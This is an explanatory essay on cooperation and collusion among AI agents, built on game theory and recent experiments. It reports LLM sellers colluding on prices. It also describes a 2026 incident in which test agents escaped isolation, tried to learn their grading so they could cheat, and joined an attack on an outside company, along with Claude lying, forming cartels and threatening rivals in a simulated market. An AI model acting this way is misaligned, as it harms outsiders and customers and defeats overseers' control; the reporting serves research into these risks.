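*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens of play money per round, and the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. Before each round, an agent could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Models without special training in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini contributed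 5.4 tokens on average and o1-preview 9.2. The researchers classed 69% of o1-mini's decisions and 51% of o1-preview's as free-riding.

The results for a third reasoning model, o3-mini, fit the paper's title less well. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. But at the highest setting it earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 everyone would get if nobody contributed. Punishment may explain the low earnings. Each punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, and o3-mini at this setting had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards of any model in the study.

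Later evidence suggests that cooperation depends more on a model's developer than on its ability to reason. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while people cooperate in about 37% of one-off games. The developer explained more of the variation than a model's size, generation or ability to reason.

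Cooperation rates followed no common trend over time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgrades its negotiating agent could therefore find that the new version cooperates much more or much less under the same instructions.

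The average also doesn't show when a model cooperates. Affonso's games often had ten rounds, and a player that defects in the last round cannot be punished for it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. In a series of deliveries, an agent that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro would cooperate on most of them and then defect on the last.

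Newer reasoning models also respond strongly to how others treat them, so they aren't simply selfish. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 averaged a cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners but 17.7 with extortionate ones. A partner's reputation had a smaller effect, with scores of 61.9 for a good reputation and 41.5 for a bad one.

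Selfishness cannot explain every failure either. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, where o3 withheld information it could have shared at no loss to itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of perfect play and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. Across all eight models, general capability barely correlated with the group's results. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, but it gives no reason to expect that smarter agents will share more.

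### Collusion on prices

The worry that price-setting software could keep prices high is older than language models. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms could arrive at high prices without communicating, and Fish and colleagues later found the same with agents based on GPT-4.

Researchers put three to eight of Anthropic's agents in a market, gave them identical costs and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One explained in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents watched a public list of prices and matched one another to the penny. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because identical competitors would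 also end up charging the same price. Studies that compare prices with a competitive benchmark are more informative.

In Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), four sellers each offer a product that costs 1.00 to make. If each seller sets the price that earns it the most given the others' prices, all charge 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per round. If they maximise their joint profit, as a monopolist would, they charge 2.05 and each earns 0.20. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves each of them with 0.08. The sellers are in much the same position as the petrol stations in the prisoner's dilemma.

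Lee measures collusion by how far average profit has moved from the competitive level to the monopoly level:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The agents played 200 rounds without communicating and could see the prices from the last 20. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. When all four sellers used the same model, Δ was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. A Claude seller therefore earned about 0.18 per round. GPT sellers captured none of the extra profit, but their customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

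Mixing the models did not reliably protect customers. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, because Gemini opened with the highest price and others followed. But Gemini profited less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took its customers, so a regulator that punished whichever seller raised prices first would miss the sellers that gained most.

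Some other differences between sellers do seem to lower prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li et al., 2026) found that two agents based on DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price when both aimed for long-run profit. The increase fell to 10% when one agent aimed only for immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to market data. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, at 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

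The number of sellers also affected prices, which were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Keppo and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with standard economics, in which collusion gets harder as more sellers join. But Lee's four Claude sellers captured most of the monopoly profit, so it would be unwise to assume a market is safe just because it has four competitors.

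The same model can behave differently depending on how a company sets it up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full record of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated a range of possible prices, moved towards the competitive price when they competed against copies of themselves. An inspector who looks only at the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of a high price.

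It's less clear whether telling agents not to collude is enough. Keppo and colleagues found that their agents did respond to such instructions. Huang and colleagues found that warnings often failed when collusion still paid and nothing in the market prevented it. A company should include the instruction but not treat it as proof that its agents compete.

### The incidents of 2026

The clearest case of agents cooperating at other people's expense began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in a harmful attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the messages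 and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents' main goal was to learn how OpenAI would grade their work so that they could cheat. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Some refused or limited what they did, but METR found that ethical doubts very rarely changed an agent's behaviour.

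The agents were generous to one another. Most shared what they discovered even when it didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some volunteered for experiments that could make their own task fail but would give the group information. One agent, which still had a large computation budget, worried about losing its chance of success, but others urged it to go ahead and it decided the sacrifice was rational. Another promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. It appears to have given in after a third agent told it to honour its commitment because the result could "save hundreds".

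These sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many of the volunteers thought they had little left to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or believed they were already disqualified. One agent proposed a risky experiment, watched others try it and then abandoned its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high. Helping peers also motivated only a minority of agents in the attack itself. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grading system and 21 mentioned helping the others, though METR did not check these classifications carefully.

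The agents also did not always coordinate well. They invented rules for reserving shared resources and objecting to plans, but one agent waited only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Another found that somebody had changed its files after it had asked everyone to leave them alone.

The July agents helped one another without being instructed to, whereas o3 wouldn't share free information even when its instructions told it to cooperate. Training may account for some of the difference. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more deferential to other agents. The review also covers an incident in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs by the UK AI Security Institute and pressured a volunteer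 who maintained open-source software. In a third case, from 2025, human hackers directed a team of Claude agents in an espionage campaign, so it is better evidence about misuse than about how agents behave when left alone.

Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only danger, because training that prevents one failure can cause another. Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, partly so that others couldn't exploit it. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market where agents run competing businesses, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training combined with business-specific training, and it disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic could correct this because it had tested its agents in a market with rivals. Apart from some basic tests of Opus 5, Anderson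 found no other multi-agent evaluation in the safety reports that developers publish with their models.

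## Reciprocity, reputation and shared rules

Ruth and Owen both eat out every Friday, so their agents will probably compete for tables again next week. If Owen's agent holds every table tonight, Ruth's agent can do the same next Friday. The risk of retaliation may keep each agent to one booking, without a contract or anyone to enforce it.

### Playing again

Let the continuation probability, δ (delta), be the probability that the two agents play another round after the current one. At δ = 0.8, a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) = 5 rounds on average. Suppose both agents follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which an agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. The payoffs are those of the original dinner table: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

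If Owen's agent keeps cooperating, it can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

If it defects tonight, it gets 3 now and 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains 1 tonight and loses 1 in each later round, so it yields no net gain if the agents expect, on average, at least one more round.

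An agent's effective δ depends on its patience as well as the probability of another round. If it values next week's dinner at 90% of tonight's, and there is an 80% chance of another round, its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The agents also mustn't know which round is the last. If Owen is moving away and both agents know which Friday is his last, neither has a reason to cooperate that night. Nothing they do the Friday before can then change what happens on the last one, so they have no reason to cooperate that Friday either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier Friday, back to tonight. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this in its experiments by letting chance decide after each round whether the game went on.

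A high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two agents that always defect are in equilibrium at any δ, because neither gains by cooperating alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that if a game has an equilibrium and some other outcome is better for every player, enough repetition can sustain the better outcome, but the original equilibrium remains possible.

They also varied δ between 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models and found that it made little difference. The theory predicts this, since they used the same payoffs as the dinner table and all three values are above one half. A run at 0.4 would have been more informative, because it could have shown whether the models were weighing the future or cooperating in any game that repeats.

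### Mistakes

Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments, is milder than grim trigger because it punishes one defection with one defection. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating gets 3 and then 0, instead of the 2 and then 2 it would get by cooperating in both rounds. Defecting gains the agent nothing if 2 + 2δ ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger with these payoffs.

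The two strategies respond differently to mistakes. Suppose a glitch on a booking site makes Owen's agent hold five tables when it meant to hold one. Under grim trigger, cooperation ends for good. Under tit-for-tat, Ruth's agent retaliates next Friday while Owen's agent, copying her last move, cooperates. They swap roles the Friday after that and keep alternating, so each averages 1.5 a round instead of 2, although neither ever intended to defect.

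A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead both agents to defect. If both make rare, independent mistakes at the same rate, they eventually spend a quarter of their rounds cooperating, half taking turns to punish each other and a quarter defecting together. Rarer mistakes make this take longer, but the average payoff still falls to 1.5, which is what the agents would get by choosing each move with a coin toss.

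The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. Let q be the probability that an agent cooperates after the other has defected. A partner that always defects then gets 3 with probability q and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2q per later round. Putting this into the earlier condition gives

q ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ)

At δ = 0.8, an agent can forgive up to three defections in eight without becoming worth exploiting. At that rate, a mistake sets off fewer than two retaliations on average. At δ = 1/2, any forgiveness makes the agent worth exploiting. Agents that expect to deal with each other for a long time can therefore be much more lenient, as most people probably are with neighbours compared with taxi drivers.

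### Reputation

Many agents will rarely meet the same partner twice. If Ruth's agent competes with a different stranger every Friday, nobody it has cheated will be there to retaliate. But if each new partner can see how the agent behaved before, the earlier calculation still applies, except that δ is now the chance of another round with anybody.

The record needn't be complete. Suppose that each defection reaches the public record with probability r, and that everybody defects against an offender from then on. Defecting gains 1 now and, with probability r, costs 1 in each of the δ/(1 − δ) rounds that the agent can still expect. It doesn't pay if

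r ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

At δ = 0.8, catching one defection in four is enough to sustain cooperation, but somebody still has to notice the defection. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a marketplace in which Anthropic let Claude agents trade on behalf of 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 when a stronger model was the seller's agent and $38 when a weaker one was. Employees with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as employees with stronger agents did. Getting a poor price isn't the same as being cheated, but people who can't tell that they got a poor price are unlikely to write accurate reviews.

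A new partner may also need to know *whom* an agent defected against. If Owen's agent is a known cheat and Ruth's agent defects against it, a new partner that sees only "defected last Friday" will treat Ruth's agent as a cheat too. Ruth's agent would therefore do better to cooperate with Owen's and protect its own record. Game theorists call an agent that leaves punishment to others a second-order free rider. If enough agents do this, cheating becomes safe. If the record also includes what Owen's agent did earlier, the new partner can recognise that the punishment was justified.

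Tewolde and colleagues tested both sorts of record on six language models, which they told to maximise their own points. The shorter record covered the partner's last three rounds. The longer one added what the partner's own partners had done before that, and so on. The longer record did slightly worse, although in theory it should work better. Both increased cooperation much less than repeated play with one partner did.

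The details suggest that the models used reputation to punish defection but not to reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. In two of the four games, every model except the two Gemini versions also defected in at least half of its opening rounds, which gave later partners a bad record to react to. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long histories poorly, and people also tend to judge others by simple rules. These results come from particular prompts and mostly low levels of reasoning, so better models or clearer summaries might produce better results.

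**False records** weaken the system in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose that an honest agent has a probability f of getting a false mark in each round. It then keeps its good name into another round with probability δ(1 − f), and this takes the place of δ in the original condition:

δ(1 − f) ≥ 1/2

At δ = 0.8, honesty is the better strategy until f reaches 37.5%. But honest agents are harmed at much lower values of f. If f is 10%, an honest agent that stays for ten rounds has a 65% chance of losing its reputation for something it didn't do. Rivals also have a motive to file false complaints, or to demand money not to file them.

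Cheap new identities are probably a bigger problem for AI agents than for people, because software can open thousands of accounts. Suppose that everybody cooperates with newcomers and a new name costs c. An agent that cheats under a new name each round earns 3 − c per round, while an honest agent earns 2, so cheating earns more whenever c is less than 1.

One answer is to make newcomers earn trust. If everyone defects against a newcomer in its first round and the newcomer has to cooperate anyway, an agent that cheats and changes its name gets 3 and then 0. This is the same punishment that tit-for-tat imposes, so it works when δ ≥ 1/2. But every honest newcomer also gets 0 in its first round, losing 2 while its partner gains only 1. A town with many visitors would incur this loss repeatedly. The alternative is to make new names harder to get, for instance by tying each agent to an identified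 owner.

### Sharing a lake

Retaliation is harder to target in a group. If one agent takes too much from a shared resource, the others can retaliate by taking more, but this also hurts the agents who took only their fair share.

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation of this problem in which language-model agents fish from one lake. According to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the agents repeatedly choose their catches and then talk, for up to 12 simulated months. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version without the talking and gives the rules for the fish stock. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Whatever remains after fishing doubles, up to that limit, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5.

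Five agents can take 10 units each every month, since the remaining 50 grow back to 100. Suppose one of them takes 20. The remaining 40 units grow to only 80, so the group must catch 30 next month instead of 50 to restore the lake. If they share this loss equally, each gives up 4 units. The greedy agent is then 6 units ahead, and each of the others is 4 behind. If all five take 20, there are no fish left.

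*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models Piatti and colleagues tested kept the lake from being depleted, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences. The original simulation had an optional hint that told each agent what would happen if everyone took as much as it was about to take. Such a hint can help an agent that misunderstands the consequences, but the greedy agent in the example already understood them.

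People have managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for centuries, sometimes without a government or private owner in charge. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how they did it in *Governing the Commons* (1990). *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that she and later researchers found many cases in which groups devised their own rules and ways of monitoring one another. One of Ostrom's principles for lasting institutions is graduated sanctions, which are penalties that rise with the seriousness and repetition of an offence. A fisher who takes a little too much once may get a warning or a small fine, while one who does it all season may lose access to the water.

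Starting with mild penalties makes sense because a first offence may be a mistake. If an honest agent accidentally exceeds its limit in 1% of rounds, a group that expels agents for a first offence has a 63% chance of expelling it within 100 rounds. Expelling agents only for a third offence reduces that chance to 8%. An agent that deliberately overfishes in every round is still expelled after three rounds.

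AI agents could abuse this leniency. If a company runs 80 copies of an agent, each copy could commit a first offence and get only a warning. A group that includes AI agents should probably count offences by principal instead. To do that, it needs to know which agents belong to which principal, so graduated sanctions, like reputation, depend on names that are hard to replace.

### Agents that write their own rules

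In most of these simulations, the researchers supply the rules, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let the agents write them. Five agents shared a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round to stay in the game. They could propose laws, written as short computer programs, that set catch limits or fines, moved savings between agents, or expelled a member. Software tested each proposal and showed the voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approved, the program took effect and ran again in every later round.

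Rehm ran each condition 40 times, five with each of eight models. When there was plenty of fish, 30 of the 40 groups with lawmaking lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 21 of the 40 without it. This result is promising but could easily be luck. If lawmaking had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, and correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made raises that figure to 21%.

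Lawmaking barely helped when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake eventually supported a catch of 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five. Only one of 40 groups with laws survived without starvation, and no group without laws did.

The agents knew that expelling a member would work and often proposed it, but they voted it down. Laws whose preview named the victim made up 17% of all proposals and passed 1.6% of the time, compared with 35% for limits on catches. Self-interest was part of the reason. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, supported its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% of the time when it named Qwen itself.

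Timing and presentation also affected whether a law passed. Rehm varied only when one law's expulsion clause would take effect. The law passed in 8% of votes when the clause applied immediately and the preview named the victim, and in 55% when the clause applied only in a later round. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap, even though most of them described the expulsion in their own words.

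One lesson for graduated sanctions is that a group should agree on its harshest penalties before anyone knows who will suffer them. The same result is also a little alarming, because agents will approve a severe measure if its effects are far enough away. Developers also can't rely on the agents' characters to determine how they vote. In a related test, a single sentence in the prompt could move the share of agents voting for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

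Under the worst scarcity, two changes each raised the number of surviving groups from one in 40 to 11. When agents reasoned at more length, all 11 surviving groups did so by reducing their membership. When groups started with 100 units in a shared treasury, ten of the 11 survivors kept all five members and shared out the reserve. The lake's shortfall was at most seven units a round, so the treasury could have covered it for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. Yet 29 of the 40 groups with a treasury failed, which suggests that they were still bad at agreeing on fairly simple rules. Even so, a reserve seems a better plan than an expulsion law where a group can build one up.

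Rules can also accumulate. Rehm's groups passed an average of about four laws per game, and each one stayed in effect. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) lists rule proliferation as one of five classic failures of groups. The others are the tragedy of the commons (everyone overuses a shared resource), coordination failures, information cascades (each agent follows those before it and ignores its own information) and free riding. Anthropic had already seen four of the five in its own teams of agents, which range from a few members to thousands.

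Anthropic's researchers reproduced the failures under controlled conditions and tried remedies from political economy, the study of how societies make collective decisions. These remedies change a group's rules, processes or incentives. Anthropic is optimistic that they can fix some of the problems, at least in the short run, but it calls its results only an early hint of which tools that work for people also work for AI agents.

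The agents in Anthropic's own teams typically share a goal, but simple rules can help agents with different users too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied such agents in four simulated settings, including a shared computing budget and a group food order. In all four, users did worse with one agent each than with a single agent that served everybody. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clear priorities improved the results. For food orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than trying again did. No single rule worked everywhere, so the designer of a shared setting first has to find out how agents fail there.

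Someone also has to enforce the rules. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes giving groups of agents explicit norms, monitoring them as they act, and rewarding or punishing them based on their behavior. This would change the agents' incentives, so safety would depend less on what each agent learned in training. The AI Safety Book considers an "AI Leviathan", a system powerful enough to enforce the rules on other AIs, and warns that humans might lose control of it. Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. An agent expelled from one platform for cheating could then continue on another.

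Agents will develop rules of some kind even if nobody designs them. Baronchelli and colleagues had groups of language-model agents play a game that rewarded two partners for choosing the same name. The groups settled on shared names by themselves, and some came to favour one name strongly even though no agent preferred it when tested alone. A convention about names is harmless, but one about what counts as a serious offer could cost people money. They would have authorised each deal their agent made, but nobody would have authorised the convention, and it isn't clear who they could complain to.

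### When the victim can't retaliate

All of these mechanisms deter an agent from defecting by making its future worse if it does. They fail if a single defection removes whoever would have punished it.

Suppose that Owen's agent, besides holding every table, reports Ruth's account for fraud, and the booking site closes it permanently. Owen gets 3 tonight. Ruth's agent can't retaliate next Friday or ever again, and Owen goes on getting his 2 a week. Honest cooperation is now at least as good as defection only if

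2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − δ, so δ ≥ 1. Defection is therefore worth more than cooperation unless the agents are certain to deal with each other again. At δ = 0.99, when the agents can expect 100 rounds, cooperation is worth 200 and defection 201.

More generally, let x be what the defector earns in each round after its defection. Cooperation then requires δ ≥ 1/(3 − x).

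| Defector's later payoff per round (x) | Smallest δ that deters it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.9 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 |

As in the single dinner, the size of the harm makes no difference to whether a party gains by defecting. Two large countries in a trade war can do each other enormous damage and still be able to retaliate, so reciprocity may restrain them. Ruth's lost account is a trivial harm, yet reciprocity does nothing to prevent it. The part of severity that matters here is whether the victim can recover. In practice, large harms are often hard to recover from. An attack that destroys a hospital's records or a country's power grid, for example, does great damage and is very hard to retaliate against.

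Fear makes the situation worse, because if Ruth's agent knows that Owen's agent can get her account closed, it has a reason to report him first. Two agents that would otherwise have booked one table each may then race to get each other's accounts closed.

Reputation could help by bringing x back down. If every other diner's agent defects against Owen's after the false report, his later payoff falls to 1 and the threshold returns to one half. But complaints usually come from victims, and Ruth can't complain because she no longer has an account. Bystanders can't punish anyone if the harm also reaches them, as it would with a released pathogen. An agent that gains enough from one defection may also no longer need partners.

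Graduated sanctions have a similar weakness, since a mild first penalty only makes sense if there will be a second chance. Ostrom's principle, though, allows a group to impose its heaviest penalty for a first offence that is serious enough. This may deter an agent that weighs the consequences and has enough to lose, but it can't deter an accident. A laboratory agent that releases a pathogen because it misread a biosafety rule never weighed the penalty. Forgiveness would have repaired Ruth and Owen's Fridays, but it can't undo the release.

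## Contracts and mediators

Retaliation and reputation restrain an agent only if it expects to need partners later. Contracts and mediators change the agents' immediate incentives, so they can make cooperation worthwhile even between strangers who will never meet again.

### A payment for defecting

A contract is an enforced agreement that attaches payments or other consequences to actions. Suppose Ruth's and Owen's agents agree that if one holds every table while the other books only one, the defector pays the cooperator 2. A lone defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2.

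| | Owen's agent cooperates | Owen's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Ruth's agent defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Ruth's agent now gets her 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever Owen's agent does. The same is true for Owen's agent, so both cooperate and nobody pays anything.

The payment could be smaller. If it is p, cooperating is better against a cooperator when 2 > 3 − p, and better against a defector when 0 + p > 1. Both conditions simplify to p > 1 because greed and fear each equal 1 in this game. In games where they differ, the payment has to exceed the larger of the two.

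Somebody has to propose the contract, accept it, check who defected and collect the payment. Here Ruth's agent could propose it and Owen's could accept. The booking site has a record of how many tables each agent holds, so it could check for defection and take the payment out of a deposit. The acceptance step matters for cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues cite an older result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie, who showed that the prisoner's dilemma does not end in cooperation if players can only promise payments without each other's consent.

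In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2022) let one agent propose a contract that the others could veto. They proved that if the range of possible contracts is rich enough and everybody can observe what happens, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total payoff. (In such an equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat that it would be better off not carrying out.) Agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) also learned such behaviour in experiments that ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to simulated traffic and pollution management.

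The theorem covers the total payoff but doesn't guarantee a fair split. Without a contract, Owen gets 1. Ruth's agent could propose that both cooperate, that Owen pay Ruth 0.9, and that a defector pay a large penalty. Owen would then get 1.1 and Ruth 2.9. Owen would get 0.1 less by refusing, so his agent accepts. In theory, the agent that makes the proposal can take almost all of the gain. The theorem's guarantee no longer holds once two agents can make proposals.

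### Handing over the decision

A mediator is a third party that agents can let decide for them, and it acts by a rule known in advance. For example, a concierge service might offer to book for both diners. If both agents delegate to it, it cooperates for both and books one table for each diner. If only one agent delegates, it defects on that agent's behalf and holds every table it can. The table below shows what Ruth gets in each case.

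| | Owen's agent cooperates | Owen's agent defects | Owen's agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ruth's agent defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Ruth's agent delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse for Ruth than staying out, and is sometimes better. If Owen's agent acts for itself, the concierge defects for Ruth, so she gets the same as if she had defected herself. If Owen's agent delegates too, she gets 2 instead of 1.

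A mediator needs no payments, and nobody has to check afterwards what the agents did, because the concierge makes the bookings itself. The agents do have to trust it to follow its rule. (Agents that can read each other's code may be able to manage without a third party.)

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents and a mediator together. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time without the mediator. When the mediator was available, they delegated to it about 96% of the time, and when both agents delegated, it cooperated 98% of the time.

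Larger groups are harder, because an outsider can profit from a deal between the others. Suppose three agents can each contribute 1 unit to a common fund, which doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among the three. If all three contribute, each gains 2 − 1 = 1. Now suppose a mediator contributes for its members whenever it has at least two. If two agents delegate to the mediator and the third stays out and contributes nothing, the third gains 4/3, which is more than 1. The two members gain only 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 each, but neither will leave, because the mediator would then stop contributing and the agent that left would get nothing.

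The remedy is for the mediator to contribute slightly less often when an agent stays out. If it contributes for two members only 75% of the time, the outsider can expect 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 and no longer gains by staying out. Ivanov and colleagues trained one mediator to maximise its members' total reward and another to do so with added constraints of this kind. With three agents, the group earned 65% of the possible reward under the simple mediator and 89% under the constrained one. With ten agents, the figures were less than 1% and 83%. In a repeated version with three agents and the constrained mediator, requiring agents to delegate for ten steps at a time raised the reward from 48% to 99%.

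In the dinner game, the concierge's threat doesn't hurt a lone delegator, because defecting is its best reply anyway. In other games, punishing an outsider also hurts the agents that delegated, so delegating is risky for an agent unsure what the others will do. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a gentler rule. Every agent submits the action it would otherwise take, and the mediator changes the delegators' actions only in ways that leave none of them worse off. If both diners' agents submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator switches both to "cooperate". In simulated social dilemmas, learning agents always delegated to this mediator and earned much more than with a punishing one.

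### Comparing the mechanisms

The most direct comparison of these mechanisms with repetition and reputation comes from Tewolde and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, in every possible match-up and three times each. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. Both earn the lower price, plus $2 for the seller who named it and minus $2 for the other, so each wants to undercut.
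- In a three-player public goods game, contributions grow by half before the players share them equally.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The models also designed the contracts and mediators. Each player proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each player then decided whether to accept the winning contract or, when the proposals were for mediators, whether to delegate to the winning mediator. For repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and the models saw the last three rounds.

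The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everybody defects and 1 is what they get if everybody cooperates fully. The last column comes from a simulation in which better-scoring models spread.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average | After better models spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
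| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, shorter record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best on average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the trust game, plain repetition beat both. A fifth game, the Stag Hunt, reversed the ranking. Full cooperation there gives each player 5. The models averaged 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, 4.89 with the longer record, and 4.96 with the shorter one. This fits the idea that players in a Stag Hunt need only reassurance that the others will cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts are too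 complicated for weaker models.

The reasons the models gave for their decisions were mostly about their own payoff and equilibrium. Kindness had little to do with their cooperation under these mechanisms. Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time.

The theorem behind the benchmark extends the earlier result about repetition to contracts, mediators and reputation with the longer record. Each can sustain a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose outcome every player prefers to that of the original equilibrium. Contracts and mediators can do so in a single round.

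The proof for mediators uses the concierge's rule. The mediator plays the better outcome if everybody delegates, and otherwise plays the old equilibrium for those who did. An agent that stays out therefore gets at most its old payoff. In the proof for contracts, each player who does its part collects a sum M from every other player. These payments cancel out if everybody does their part, but a player who doesn't pays without receiving anything, and is worse off if M is large enough. With two players and M = 2, this is the contract between Ruth and Owen.

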